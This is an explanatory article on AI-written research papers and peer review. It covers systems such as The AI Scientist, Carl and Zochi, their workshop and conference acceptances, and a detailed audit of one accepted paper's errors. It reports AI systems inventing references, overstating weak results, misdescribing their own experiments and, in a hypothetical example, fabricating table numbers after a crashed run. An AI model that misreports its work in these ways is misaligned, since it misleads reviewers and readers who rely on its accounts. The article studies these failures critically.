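# AI-written research papers, peer review, and the gap between looking sound and being sound

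## What is an AI-written research paper, and what does peer review check?

An AI-written research paper is a scientific paper for which software, not a person, proposed the idea, ran the experiments and wrote the text. Such software, called an *AI scientist system*, uses large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Journals and conferences use peer review to decide what to publish. Other researchers in the field read a submission and recommend accepting or rejecting it.

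In 2025, reviewers for a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference gave a paper from an AI scientist system scores high enough for acceptance. Other venues have since accepted such papers. People who later examined the code and results behind some of them found errors that the reviewers had missed. Whether reviewers can catch such errors depends on what the system produces besides the paper and how much of it they see.

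### The research pipeline

The AI Scientist, which the Tokyo company Sakana AI developed with university researchers, is a well-documented example. It works in machine learning, where experiments can run entirely on a computer. The first version, described by Lu, Lu and colleagues (2024) in *The AI Scientist*, started from a small working program supplied by people and cost roughly $10 to $15 per paper. The second version, described by Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025), writes its own code from scratch. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) covers both versions and divides the work into four phases.

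The system first builds an archive of ideas. For each idea it writes a title, a hypothesis and an experimental plan, and the first version also rates the idea from 1 to 10 for interestingness, novelty and feasibility. It then searches Semantic Scholar, a database of academic papers, drops ideas that are too similar to existing work, and saves the remaining plans and ratings to a file. In the worked example from 2024, a project on diffusion models (programs that generate data by removing noise step by step), the system rated its idea 9 for interestingness and 8 for novelty. Lu and colleagues note that language models tend to overrate ideas in this way.

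The second step is to run experiments. The first version runs up to five in sequence. When a program crashes, a coding assistant receives the error message and can try up to four times to fix the code. After each experiment, the system writes notes in a kind of laboratory journal. The second version explores more widely by building a tree of experiments, in which each node is one attempt. The tree grows in four stages: a basic prototype, tuning of the settings, the main experiments, and ablation studies, which remove or change one component at a time to see what it contributed. At the end of each stage, a language model chooses the most promising node as the starting point for the next stage.

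This phase produces the most records. According to Yamada and colleagues, each node holds the experiment script, a written plan, the error trace if the script crashed, the running time, the performance metrics, the plotting script, and feedback from language models on the run and the plots. The raw measurements go into separate result files. Some nodes repeat an experiment with different random seeds (the starting values for a run's random choices) so that the paper can report an average and a spread.

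The system labels a node "buggy" if the code crashes or if a model that can read images flags problems in the plots. It labels every other node "non-buggy", but the code in a non-buggy node can still test something other than what the plan describes.

In the third phase, the system writes the paper and produces its source text and a PDF. The first version fills in a blank conference template section by section from its journal and plots, then spends up to 20 rounds searching for references. The second version drafts the text in one pass, then revises it. The 2024 version's prompt instructs the language model to use only real experimental results and real citations, but this doesn't ensure that the model complies. For the worked example, Lu and colleagues checked the paper against the experimental logs themselves, and the main numbers in its table matched exactly.

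The last step is self-review. An *automated reviewer*, a language-model system, reads the PDF and returns scores, comments and a recommendation to accept or reject the paper. This review is added to the rest of the output.

A paper's *artifacts* are the code, data, result files and logs behind it. Human research projects have them too, though they are often less organized. An AI scientist system can routinely record every attempt, so in principle someone can retrace an AI-written paper more completely than most human-written ones.

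### How conference review works

Machine-learning researchers publish mainly at conferences. Three of the largest are the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) and the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). In a retrospective on its 2026 reviewing, ICLR (2026) reported 19,525 submissions and 76,139 reviews by 18,054 reviewers, or about four reviews per person.

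Reviewing is double-blind, meaning that authors and reviewers do not learn each other's identities. Several reviewers read each paper and post their reviews. The authors reply, and the reviewers can then change their scores. An area chair, who is responsible for a batch of papers, weighs the reviews and replies and explains the decision in a *meta-review*. More senior chairs compare decisions across batches.

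Reviewers for NeurIPS 2026 give a paper separate scores from 1 to 4 for quality, clarity, significance and originality. "Quality" covers technical soundness, including whether the methods are appropriate and the evidence supports the claims. Reviewers also give an overall score from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept) and rate their confidence in their own assessment from 1 to 5. A confidence score of 3 means the reviewer is "fairly confident" but did not carefully check the mathematics and other details. Only the description of a 5 includes having checked them carefully. NeurIPS also tells area chairs to give more weight to the quality of a review than to its confidence score, which "may be more a measure of personality".

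Soundness is therefore only one of the things reviewers judge. A study that carefully repeats a known experiment can be sound but unoriginal, and a paper with a striking new idea can rely on a flawed experiment. NeurIPS combines these considerations in its overall score. It gives a paper with technical flaws as an example of a 2 and a paper with well-known results as an example of a 1, the lowest score, so a flawless but unoriginal paper can score below a flawed one. ICLR also asks its reviewers separately whether the paper supports its claims and whether the work is significant. An outsider who sees only "accept" or "reject" can't tell which consideration decided the outcome.

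A paper's chance of acceptance depends on which part of the conference it is submitted to. The *main track* is the principal, selective programme. NeurIPS accepted 24.5% of main-track submissions in 2025, according to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). ICLR accepted 32% in 2025 and 27% in 2026, according to an ICLR fact sheet (2026). These rates count every valid submission, including withdrawn papers. Authors withdrew more than 5,000 papers from ICLR in 2026, and the conference accepted about 39% of the papers that stayed until a decision.

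*Workshops* are smaller meetings on a single theme held alongside the conference (40 at ICLR in 2026), with a lower bar for acceptance. The workshop that reviewed The AI Scientist's papers in 2025 was "I Can't Believe It's Not Better" (ICBINB), which collects interesting negative results. Lu and colleagues report that it accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% for the conference's main track. The review procedure need not differ much. In its 2026 *reviewer guidelines*, ICBINB asks for "timely and substantive reviews", a phrase that also appears in ICLR's guide for main-track reviewers, and refers reviewers to ICLR's codes of ethics and conduct.

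### What reviewers receive

All of these venues ask reviewers to judge correctness. ICML, for instance, tells them to review the "correctness and merits" of each submission. But reviewers work from a manuscript. At NeurIPS, this is a PDF with up to nine pages of main text, followed by references, optional appendices and a checklist in which the authors answer questions about their own practice, including reproducibility.

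NeurIPS encourages authors to submit code and data in a separate file, but doesn't require reviewers to read it. ICLR's guide doesn't require this either, but suggests that reviewers look there before asking the authors a question. NeurIPS warns that nobody has vetted the submitted code for security and recommends that reviewers run it only in an isolated environment, which they have to set up themselves. Its description of a good code submission lists training code, evaluation code and the software they depend on, but not logs of the authors' own runs. Without those logs, a reviewer can see what the code would do but can't check what happened when the authors ran it.

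ICLR reviewers in 2026 had about three weeks to review several papers and weren't required to look beyond the PDFs, so most of them probably read only those. This is *manuscript-only review*, in which the judge sees the paper but not its artifacts.

Conferences sometimes check a paper against outside records. ICLR ran software over its 2026 submissions to find references to publications that do not exist, a common by-product of writing with language models. At least three people looked at each paper with suspicious references, and the conference rejected those in which they confirmed an invented one. Conferences can check references this way because public databases list published research, but no comparable database lists the experiments researchers have run.

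Repeating experiments is separate from peer review. Volunteers have organised it since 2018 through the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, which covers results that are already published. The challenge became an official NeurIPS track only in 2026, according to NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026*.

### Apparent and actual soundness

Suppose an AI scientist system writes a paper about a new schedule for the learning rate, the setting that controls how much a model changes at each step of training. A table compares the new schedule with the standard one on three sets of images. Each entry gives the average and standard deviation of five runs. The new schedule does better by about one percentage point on each set, and the text discusses the smallest improvement with suitable caution.

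The log in the project folder shows that the program ran out of memory on the first set of images and stopped before it measured anything. There are no result files. The language model generated plausible numbers to fill the table.

This paper has high *apparent soundness*, meaning that its claims look well supported to someone who reads only the paper. It has no *actual soundness*, meaning that its claims do not follow from the work that really took place, as shown by code, data and logs. Its numbers are *fabricated results*, which no run produced. They are believable and agree with each other, so more careful reading will not expose them. The schedule may still work very well, because actual soundness concerns whether the evidence supports a claim, not whether the claim is true.

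The example is invented and extreme. Real cases are more mixed, and the 2024 paper on diffusion models contains several errors, some harder to detect than others. It presents a change from 0.090 to 0.093 as a "3.3% improvement" on a measure where lower is better, which an attentive reader can catch from the text. It also names the wrong model of graphics processor, which a reader could detect only with information about the machine. One branch of the new method is supposed to work on an enlarged version of the input. In the code, a layer does expand two numbers to four, but the next lines use only the first two, so the enlargement has no real effect. Lu and colleagues found this error even though the table of results matched the logs, which shows that a paper can report genuine numbers and still explain them wrongly.

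### Training data, test data and leakage

A number from a real run can also mislead, in machine learning usually because of how researchers divide their data. A model learns from the *training data*. Researchers use a second portion, the *validation data*, to choose between versions of the model and adjust its settings. They hold back the *test data* until the end, because the score that matters comes from cases not used to build or choose the model.

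*Data leakage* occurs when test data gets into training or model selection. Suppose a model gets 60% of new cases right, but 200 of the 1,000 test cases were also in its training data and it has memorised them. It gets those 200 right and 60% of the other 800, for a total of 680. The paper reports 68% accuracy, and nothing in the results table looks wrong.

*Post-hoc selection*, which means trying many experiments and reporting the one with the best test result, has a similar effect without any overlap in the data. If twenty versions of a method are equally good, and chance shifts each test score independently with a standard deviation of one point, the best score will on average be almost two points above the true level. A reader who sees only that score will mistake the difference for a real improvement.

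The AI Scientist's second version downloads public datasets where it can, and many of these are already split into the three portions. When a system generates its own data, the separation depends entirely on the system's own code.

### Measuring a reviewer's errors

A human or automated reviewer can err by accepting a bad paper or rejecting a good one. The *false positive rate* is the share of papers deserving rejection that the reviewer accepts. The *false negative rate* is the share of papers deserving acceptance that the reviewer rejects.

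Plain accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is a poor summary of a reviewer's performance because most submissions are rejected. Lu and colleagues calculate that rejecting every paper in a sample of ICLR papers from 2017 to 2024 would be right 65% of the time. *Balanced accuracy* removes this advantage by averaging the share of good papers that the reviewer accepts and the share of bad papers that the reviewer rejects.

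balanced accuracy = ½ × [(1 − false negative rate) + (1 − false positive rate)]

A perfect reviewer scores 1. A reviewer who rejects every paper scores 0.5, the same as tossing a coin, because they judge all of the bad papers correctly and none of the good ones.

Lu and colleagues take their figures for human reviewers from a 2021 NeurIPS experiment in which two independent committees judged the same papers, about a tenth of all submissions. The false positive rate was 0.17 and the false negative rate 0.52, which gives a balanced accuracy of about 0.66. This calculation uses the other committee's decision as the right answer, so if both committees accepted the learning-rate paper with its made-up table, that would count as a correct decision. Measuring how often reviewers accept unsound work requires papers whose flaws someone has already established from the artifacts.

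## Which AI-written papers have been accepted, and how much did people do?

Three companies sent papers by AI scientist systems to workshops at ICLR 2025, and reviewers approved papers from all three. Autoscience Institute, a startup, announced its acceptances in early March 2025. Sakana AI's case is the best documented. Intology, another startup, later got a paper into the main track of a different conference. Each company claimed a first, partly because they counted different things. Sakana AI, for instance, counted only papers that no person had edited.

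### Sakana AI's three submissions

Lu and colleagues submitted three papers by the second version of The AI Scientist only to ICBINB, the workshop on negative results. They first got permission from ICLR's leadership, the workshop's organisers and an ethics board at the University of British Columbia. The workshop reviewed 43 papers. Its reviewers knew that some might be AI-generated but not which ones, and they could opt out of reviewing such papers. According to Yamada and colleagues, the reviewers learned about the experiment itself only after the reviews were in.

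One of the three papers tested whether an extra penalty during training helps a neural network handle new combinations of familiar parts, and found no significant benefit. The reviewers gave it 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, an average of 6.33, which put it in roughly the top 45% of submissions. The other two papers scored too low for acceptance.

Two of the three reviewers let Yamada and colleagues publish their reviews. One gave the paper a 7 with a confidence of 4, meaning confident but not certain. The other gave it a 6 with a confidence of 2, which the form defines as meaning that the reviewer quite likely did not understand central parts of the paper.

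The workshop never formally accepted the paper. The team and the organisers had agreed in advance to withdraw any successful submission, because researchers had not yet settled whether AI-generated papers belong in the same venues as human ones. The organisers therefore skipped the meta-review that would have decided the outcome. Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025) acknowledged that the organisers could in theory still have rejected the paper. A year later, Lu and colleagues reported in *Nature* that, according to the organisers, the workshop would in all likelihood have accepted it. That is easy to believe, since the workshop took 70% of submissions and this one ranked in the upper half.

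The team also reviewed all three papers by the standards of ICLR's main track. They judged one good enough for the workshop and none good enough for the main conference. They also found errors in the successful paper that its reviewers had missed.

### How people selected the papers

People chose the ideas for the three submissions from about forty that the system produced. Yamada and colleagues gave the system the workshop's theme, taken from its website, and got about twenty ideas. They then changed the prompt to encourage applications in areas such as finance, agriculture and public health, and got about twenty more. They picked two from the first batch and one from the second, looking for ideas that fitted the theme, seemed interesting and differed from one another.

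The system then carried out each of the three projects several times from start to finish, with a different random seed each time, and every run produced a complete manuscript. People read the manuscripts for each project and submitted the one they thought was the most coherent and scientifically the best.

Lu and colleagues say that they filtered the most promising outputs by hand "at each stage", based on whether the idea suited the workshop, whether the formatting was correct, and whether the code ran without errors and correctly implemented the idea. Judging the last criterion requires looking at the code, which the workshop's reviewers were not asked to do. So people had already checked the code to some extent before peer review, though evidently not thoroughly enough to catch every error.

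In response to the suggestion that people had helped, Sakana AI said that no one edited the code, results, figures or text of the chosen paper. Yamada and colleagues compare their role to that of a professor who looks over the work of many students and decides what is ready to submit. They argue that the system would have produced similar papers anyway with enough runs, and that they could have avoided choosing among the manuscripts by sending them all to the reviewers, which they didn't want to do. Lu and colleagues likewise argue that without the filtering, the same papers would have existed within a larger and more expensive set.

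This is a good answer to anyone who suspects ghostwriting. It doesn't show how often the system writes an acceptable paper, and Yamada and colleagues say openly that they didn't try to find out. They wanted to know whether at least one paper could survive review. People chose which papers to submit, so the success rate of one in three reflects their selection as well as the system's writing.

Even that rate isn't high for this venue, which accepts about two of every three submissions. Jodi Schneider, an information scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, said in Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn't ready* that a mediocre graduate student could do as well. But the system was much faster. Jeff Clune, one of the researchers behind it, estimated that a paper took up to 15 hours and cost about $140. If that estimate covers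 only a single run, the discarded runs add to the cost.

### Carl at the ICLR workshops

According to Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* (2026), ICLR workshops accepted three of the four papers that Autoscience submitted from its system, Carl, and the amount of human input varied between the papers.

AI News (2025) describes that input. At certain points in a project, staff gave Carl a "continue" or "stop" signal so that it wouldn't waste computing time. They also checked and formatted the citations. Some of the language models Carl used had no interface for other software, so staff copied their output across by hand. For the first paper, staff also helped write the section on related work and polished the language, which later submissions did not need.

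The "continue" and "stop" signals are a form of selection, although Autoscience says they did not affect the specifics of the research. Stopping weak projects early has much the same effect as discarding weak manuscripts at the end. Eliot Cowan, the company's founder, said in *Startup Autoscience says its AI agent Carl just wrote the first academically peer-reviewed paper* (Buntz, 2025) that the company sometimes produced more papers than its staff could read. The four submissions were probably a small part of Carl's output.

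Before submitting the work, Autoscience staff also went through every line of Carl's code and reran the experiments, and researchers from several universities examined the results at a hackathon. If these checks were as thorough as the company says, they covered much more than a workshop reviewer could, although the company was checking its own product.

In April 2025 Autoscience reported another acceptance, this time of a full-length paper at an ICLR workshop. The paper was about using a language model's internal state at the start of a response to predict whether the model will refuse a request. Autoscience says people changed only the citations and formatting.

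Autoscience and Sakana AI disagreed about whose result was more significant. In a footnote to its announcement, Sakana AI discussed a rival group, unnamed but recognisably Autoscience, whose papers had gone to ICLR's Tiny Papers track. It pointed out that people had written parts of those papers and that the track deliberately sets a lower bar than most workshops. It also said the track had accepted the papers even though the reviewers, on average, recommended rejection. According to Buntz, Autoscience replied that Carl had a better acceptance rate, had passed the meta-review that Sakana AI's paper never faced, and had succeeded at standard workshops rather than at a niche venue for negative results.

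Both sides have a point. Carl's papers went through the whole process, while Sakana AI's paper had better reviews and no human editing. But when a paper is accepted against its reviewers' average recommendation, the acceptance is weak evidence that they thought the work was good. Comparing the acceptance rates of 3 out of 4 and 1 out of 3 also means little, because each company chose what to submit.

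### Zochi, from workshop to main conference

Intology's system, Zochi, had two papers accepted at ICLR 2025 workshops. One proposed a way to adapt a language model to several skills without improvements in one harming another. It received scores of 7, 6 and 7, according to river (2025) in *AI-authored papers*, a post on a peer-review forum. The other paper was about *jailbreaking*, or getting a language model to give answers that its safety measures are supposed to prevent.

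Intology then submitted *Tempest*, an expanded version of the jailbreaking paper, to the 2025 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), a leading conference on language technology. This was a much harder test. ACL (2025) received more than 8,300 submissions and accepted 1,700 for the main conference, or about 20%, and another 1,392 for a secondary publication called Findings. *Tempest* got into the main proceedings with a meta-review score of 4, which Intology says put it in the top 8.2% of submissions.

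Intology says people gave Zochi only a general research area, new jailbreaking methods. Zochi chose the specific direction, devised and programmed the method, ran the experiments and wrote the text. People made the figures, formatted the paper and corrected minor errors. They also reviewed the paper internally several times, verified all the results and code, and wrote the replies to reviewers without using Zochi. The paper lists human researchers as its authors, and Intology recommends naming AI systems only in the acknowledgements.

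Zochi largely carried out the research, but people vetted it and handled the entire exchange with reviewers, in which authors defend their work and clear up misunderstandings. Staff who found a serious error during the internal checks would presumably have fixed it or held the paper back. Intology therefore overstates Zochi's role when it calls it the first AI system to pass peer review "independently" at a conference of ACL's rank. ACL's main conference is still much more selective than the workshop that reviewed Sakana AI's papers, and Intology says it submitted only this one paper. But the account of who did what comes only from Intology, and Scientific American reports the achievement as the company's claim.

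### Consent and reviewers' time

Sakana AI asked the conference before submitting anything and, after talking to the organisers, settled on three papers to avoid overburdening the reviewers. The other two companies, Autoscience and Intology, seem to have acted differently. Undark reports that Carl's reviewers did not know they were reading AI-written work. AI News reports that Autoscience withdrew Carl's papers after acceptance, while conferences worked out their rules, but does not mention any permission beforehand. After the reviews were in, Intology was still discussing with the workshop organisers whether and how to present Zochi's results, according to a statement quoted in a reply to river's post. Its announcement of the ACL paper does not mention an agreement with that conference.

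Autoscience argues that legitimate results belong in the public record wherever they come from, but that readers should be able to tell which work is purely machine-made. There is also a practical reason not to tell reviewers that a machine wrote a paper: they may judge it more harshly, or more leniently, than the same paper from a person. Sakana AI raised the question of whether reviewers should judge the science on its merits before they learn where it came from.

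Reviewers, however, have an interest in how their work is used. They review because the system depends on it and because others review their papers in turn. A company that submits an AI-written paper gets an expert evaluation of its product and possibly publicity. Buntz quotes Cowan as saying that peer review "builds credibility" for Autoscience's systems. Cowan added that it also contributes to the scientific community, but reviewers might reasonably want to be asked before their work is used this way.

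Sakana AI's arrangement shows that reviewers can consent to a test without ruining it, because they can know that some papers are machine-written without knowing which. But reviewers who disliked the idea could opt out, and those who stayed had been warned, so they may not have read quite as they normally would. That seems a minor drawback, and the results of an unannounced test also have problems if the conference then has to decide what to do with the papers.

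Thousands of AI-written submissions would be hard to review, because a system can write a paper overnight and checking one properly takes a person far longer. *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025), an abstract that Sakana AI's team presented about its system at the same workshop, describes verifying AI outputs as time-intensive. Yanan Sui of Tsinghua University, the senior workshop chair for ICLR 2026, told Scientific American that AI-written papers would probably make things "much worse" for conferences. Aaron Schein, one of the organisers of the workshop that reviewed Sakana AI's papers, thought nobody could take away the ability to produce them.

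### A conference for AI authors

Agents4Science, an online conference held on 22 October 2025, avoided the problem of consent by inviting AI-led papers. Every paper had to have an AI system as its first author, though people could be co-authors. Its organisers, Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, report in *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (2025) that they received 315 submissions and rejected 62 as incomplete.

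Language models did most of the reviewing. Three models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, each scored all 253 complete papers from 1 to 6. The 79 papers that averaged at least 4 went to a human expert, who did not see the models' reviews and sometimes disagreed with them. The organisers accepted 48 papers, or 19%. ACL's acceptance rate is similar, but the two rates aren't comparable, because the papers came from a different pool and most of the rejected ones never reached a human reviewer.

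Authors had to declare how much of the work AI had done at four stages: forming the hypothesis, designing and carrying out the experiments, analysing the results, and writing the paper. For each stage, they chose one of four bands, from at least 95% human to at least 95% AI.

| Declared share of AI work | All submissions | Accepted papers |
|---|---|---|
| At least 95% AI at every stage | 23.3% | 14.9% |
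| More than half AI at every stage (includes the row above) | 56.7% | 55.3% |

Bianchi and colleagues take the drop in the first row as a sign that better papers tended to have more human involvement, but the evidence is thin. The percentages imply that about 7 of roughly 59 almost wholly AI-made submissions were accepted, or 12%, compared with about 21% of the rest. With so few papers, a gap of that size could well be chance. The second row shows hardly any difference. The declarations were also the authors' own estimates, and it isn't obvious how anyone would tell 90% from 95%. People were more involved in hypotheses and experimental design, and left more of the analysis and writing to AI.

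Only 16.7% of the accepted papers, about eight, used a specialised research agent like The AI Scientist. Most authors used general-purpose models such as GPT, Gemini and Claude, and put the steps together themselves. The conference is therefore better evidence about scientists who delegate much of their work to chatbots and similar tools than about software that runs a whole project alone.

The organisers also checked the references. Software searched the web for each one, using its title and other details, and flagged any it couldn't find. About 44% of the submissions, 111 papers, had no flagged references. The other 142 had at least one reference that might not exist. Some of those flags will be false alarms, since a real but obscure publication can be hard to find online. The check would also pass a real paper that doesn't support the claim it is cited for. Several authors reported that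 their models invented references and overstated weak results.

### Acceptances in 2026

A documented case from 2026 also comes from Sakana AI, which this time presents the paper as joint work between people and AI. *The Agentic Scientist* (Lange, Grillotti and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor to The AI Scientist that can work with or without researchers. The team used a development version to help write a single paper, which the artificial-life conference ALIFE 2026 accepted as a talk in its main programme. One reviewer recommended a strong accept, one a weak accept and one a weak reject. The last questioned whether the paper suited the conference and asked for clearer notation and technical explanations.

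The paper is about Error Diffusion, an older way of training neural networks without backpropagation, the standard method of passing errors back through the network layer by layer. People chose this subject and the benchmarks. They also set rules for what counted as a valid implementation, so that the system couldn't get a good score by using backpropagation indirectly. Within those rules, the system proposed variations, programmed them, ran the experiments and drew the plots. When the project moved from classifying images to controlling simulated robots and playing a game, people transferred the best version and prepared the new environments.

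Lange and colleagues measured how much they had changed the text, which none of the earlier accounts did. Before submission, they added words equal to 17.5% of the system's draft and deleted 10.7% of it. After acceptance, they revised the paper in response to the reviewers, adding words equal to 32.8% of the submitted version and deleting 15.6% of it.

But word counts are a crude measure of what people contributed. They don't reflect the choice of subject, and some of the smallest edits mattered most. In the draft, the new method "significantly exceeds" a version trained by backpropagation. After adding proper statistics, the researchers changed this to "performs on par with". They also checked that the code ran the tests described in the paper, removed several citations that didn't support the claims attached to them, and added the missing reference to the original work on Error Diffusion.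 Without these corrections, the reviewers would have received a more impressive paper whose data didn't support its main result.

The same system also completed 70 research projects without this kind of help, on tasks people had prepared, and wrote a manuscript for each. Lange and colleagues scored these manuscripts with an automated reviewer and did not submit them to a conference. They note that the scores estimate how good a paper looks to a reviewer and do not establish that the science is correct.

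The Awesome AI Auto-Research Team's *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), which surveys developments up to June of that year, concluded that systems working alone did not yet consistently reach the standard of major venues. ICLR's main conference does not allow purely AI-written submissions and requires authors who use AI to explain how, Sui told Scientific American, but he admitted that conferences usually have no reliable way to detect AI-generated text. Companies that follow these rules therefore can't repeat Sakana AI's experiment on the main track without special permission, and any list of AI-written acceptances will leave out papers that broke the rules.

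The table below compares the documented cases. A dash marks a missing figure or detail.

| System or event | Venue | Acceptance rate | Result | What people did | Arrangement with the venue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist, second version | ICLR 2025 workshop | 70% | 1 of 3 passed review (6, 7, 6) | Chose ideas and manuscripts; edited nothing | Agreed in advance; withdrawn |
| Carl | ICLR 2025 workshops | – | 3 of 4 accepted, then a full-length paper | Stopped or continued projects; citations and formatting; some text in the first paper | Reviewers of the first four not told; papers withdrawn |
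| Zochi | ICLR 2025 workshops | – | 2 accepted (one with 7, 6, 7) | – | Discussed after review |
| Zochi | ACL 2025 main conference | About 20% | 1 accepted (meta-review score 4) | Chose the area; figures, corrections and checks; replies to reviewers | Human authors; no prior agreement reported |
| Agents4Science | Its own conference, 2025 | 19% | 48 of 253 accepted | Varied; under 5% at every stage in 14.9% of accepted papers | AI-led papers invited |
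| The Agentic Scientist | ALIFE 2026 main programme | – | 1 accepted (strong accept, weak accept, weak reject) | Chose the subject and benchmarks; checked results; edited text | Human authors |

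## What was wrong with the workshop paper that reviewers accepted?

The paper that passed review at the ICLR workshop, *Compositional Regularization* (2025), describes a failed attempt to improve neural networks. Yamada and colleagues published it with their own margin comments, extracts from its code and two of its three reviews, so anyone can compare what the reviewers read with what the system had done.

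### The hypothesis and the experiment

*Compositional generalisation* is the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts. Someone who can work out 3+4 and 7×2 can also work out 7+4, even if they have never seen that sum. Neural networks often struggle with this. The AI Scientist's hypothesis was that a penalty during training would help by pushing a network to represent an expression in terms of its parts.

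The system originally planned to test this on SCAN and COGS, two standard benchmarks for compositional generalisation, and then on translation and other language tasks. It also planned to compare the penalty with rival methods. The finished paper reports tests only on arithmetic problems, such as "3+4" and "7*2", which the system generated itself.

The network is an LSTM (long short-term memory), which reads a sequence one symbol at a time. It converts each symbol into a list of numbers called an *embedding*. The embedding for "3" is the same wherever "3" appears. The network uses the embedding to update its *hidden state*, another list of numbers that serves as a memory of everything read so far. After the last symbol, it turns the hidden state into a single number, its answer. The code counts an answer as correct if it is within 0.5 of the true result.

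According to the paper, the penalty applies to the hidden state:

penalty = 1/(T − 1) × Σ ‖hₜ₊₁ − hₜ‖²

Here T is the number of symbols, hₜ is the hidden state after symbol t, and the sum runs over every step from one symbol to the next. For "3+4", the penalty is the average of two squared distances: how far the hidden state moves when the network reads "+", and how far it moves when it reads "4". Training then minimises

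total loss = prediction error + λ × penalty

where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

The system used 1,000 expressions for training and 200 for testing. Without the penalty, the network got about 84% of the test expressions right. Larger values of λ reduced the penalty, as intended, but did not raise test accuracy and sometimes lowered it. The network also did worse on expressions with more operators. The system concluded that this kind of penalty may not be enough to produce compositional generalisation.

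### A test set full of training examples

The paper describes the 200 test expressions as "not seen during training". Yamada and colleagues read the code and found this was wrong. The function that generates the data randomly picks two digits from 1 to 9 and either addition or multiplication, so only 162 different expressions are possible, and nothing in it keeps training expressions out of the test set. The team generated the data ten times and found that, on average, about 57% of the test set overlapped with the training set.

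A made-up example shows what this kind of leakage does to a comparison. Suppose the network always gets expressions from its training right, and gets a share *a* of the new ones right. Its measured accuracy is then

0.57 + 0.43a

If *a* is 60% without the penalty and 70% with it, the measured scores are 82.8% and 87.1%. A real improvement of 10 points shows up as only 4.3 points. On a test of 200 questions, a score in this range has a standard deviation of about 2.5 points from chance alone, so a researcher could easily dismiss the gap as noise.

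Leakage usually makes a method look better than it is. Here it made two versions of a network look more alike, and the paper's main claim was that they performed about equally well. Test questions that both versions have already seen in training bring their scores closer together, whether or not the penalty helps with new questions.

The true overlap was probably much greater than 57%. If a program draws 1,000 training expressions at random from 162, the chance that it never draws a particular one is (161/162)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.2%, so nearly every test expression would have appeared in training. The 57% figure probably comes from counting each repeated expression only once. 200 random draws from 162 possibilities contain about 115 different expressions, which is just over 57% of 200. Even if all four operators were used, which gives 324 possible expressions, about 95% of the test set would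 overlap.

With an overlap of 99.8%, a 10-point improvement on new expressions would raise the measured score by only 0.02 points. Yamada and colleagues print the function as an example, so some experiments may have used a different one. But any experiment that did use it hardly tested generalisation, because it mostly measured how well the network had learned its training examples. A score of 84% would mean that the network hadn't fully learned even those. The paper therefore provides almost no evidence about whether the penalty works, though it may well be useless.

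### A penalty on a different part of the network

In the code, the penalty applies to the embeddings, not the hidden state. The program stores the embeddings in a variable called "hidden_states", which may be how the wrong term got into the paper.

This changes the hypothesis. A penalty on the hidden state limits how much the network's memory changes at each step. A penalty on the embeddings pulls together the representations of adjacent symbols. In random arithmetic, every digit eventually appears next to every operator, so the penalty makes all the symbols' representations more alike. The network has to distinguish a 3 from a 7 to answer correctly, so it isn't surprising that a stronger penalty sometimes hurt performance.

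The printed code also makes the penalty weaker than the formula does. The formula adds the squared differences across all the numbers in an embedding, while the code averages them. Each embedding has 64 numbers, so the same λ produces a penalty 64 times smaller.

Yamada and colleagues treat the mix-up mainly as a problem of wording. They think the implementation looks correct, and suggest that the paper should refer to embeddings explicitly or add experiments that penalise the hidden state. This is defensible, because the system's original plan did not specify which part of the network to penalise. But readers would have concluded that penalising the hidden state had failed, when the system hadn't tried it. Lu and colleagues checked before submission that the code implemented the idea correctly, but they evidently did not require it to match the paper's formula.

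The reasoning behind the penalty is weak even if it applies to the hidden state. In Idle Words' *The Promises and Pitfalls of AI Scientists* (2025), a researcher who had read the manuscript pointed out that a hidden state that never changed would satisfy the penalty perfectly. Such a state would carry no information about the expression, whereas compositionality requires the output to depend on the parts. The paper is therefore wrong to assume that a low penalty is a sign of compositionality. Yamada and colleagues made a similar point in a margin comment, calling the paper's interpretation "a stretch". The objection doesn't prove that the penalty is harmful, because in practice the prediction error would stop training from reaching a hidden state that never changes.

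The researcher also thought arithmetic was a poor choice of task. According to a note on the annotated copy of *Compositional Regularization*, reading "3+400", for example, should change the hidden state more than reading "3+4". A penalty on large changes would work against this.

### Charts that contradict the text

The paper's appendix describes a version of the network with an *attention mechanism*, which lets it draw on its hidden states from every step instead of only the last one. According to the text, this version was about as accurate as the plain LSTM, but the chart beside it shows the attention version at 100%, far above the LSTM. Based on this misreading, the system argued that since attention hadn't helped, the difficulty might lie in deeper limitations of the architecture.

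Yamada and colleagues doubted the 100% score and reran the experiment. With the original digits, the attention version again scored 100% and the LSTM scored 85%. When they replaced the digits with numbers from 10 to 19, the attention version fell to 56% and the LSTM to 0%. They concluded that the original task was too easy.

This is probably right, but it doesn't show how well either version generalises. Ten numbers make only 100 pairs per operator, so if the team kept the same sample sizes, nearly all the new test expressions would also have appeared in training. The LSTM's 0% suggests it could not even learn its training examples when the numbers and answers were larger.

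Other mismatches are less serious. One caption says validation accuracy falls as expressions become more complex, but the graph shows validation loss, a measure of error, rising, which the team notes means roughly the same thing. Another caption gives the LSTM's accuracy as 84% beside a curve that reaches only about 40%, probably because the graph cuts off the later part of training. The paper understates the benefit of larger embeddings, although its chart shows that accuracy rose with size before levelling off. The introduction mentions nested expressions, but the data contained none.

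The references also have problems. The paper credits the LSTM to a 2016 textbook by Goodfellow and colleagues instead of to Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber, who introduced it in 1997. Sakana AI gave this as an example of the system's "embarrassing citation errors". Another reference lists "Mentor" as an author.

Finally, the paper's list of settings is partly wrong. It includes penalty strengths of 0.3 and 0.7, which the experiments did not use, and omits 0.01, which they did. It also lists an activation function (a standard component of neural networks) that the system did not use.

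### What the reviewers wrote

Two reviewers' comments are public. The more confident of the two, who gave the paper a 7, described the penalty as acting on the hidden state, "squeezing" it to encourage composition. Yamada and colleagues had warned of this misunderstanding. The reviewer had read the paper correctly, but the paper misdescribed the experiment.

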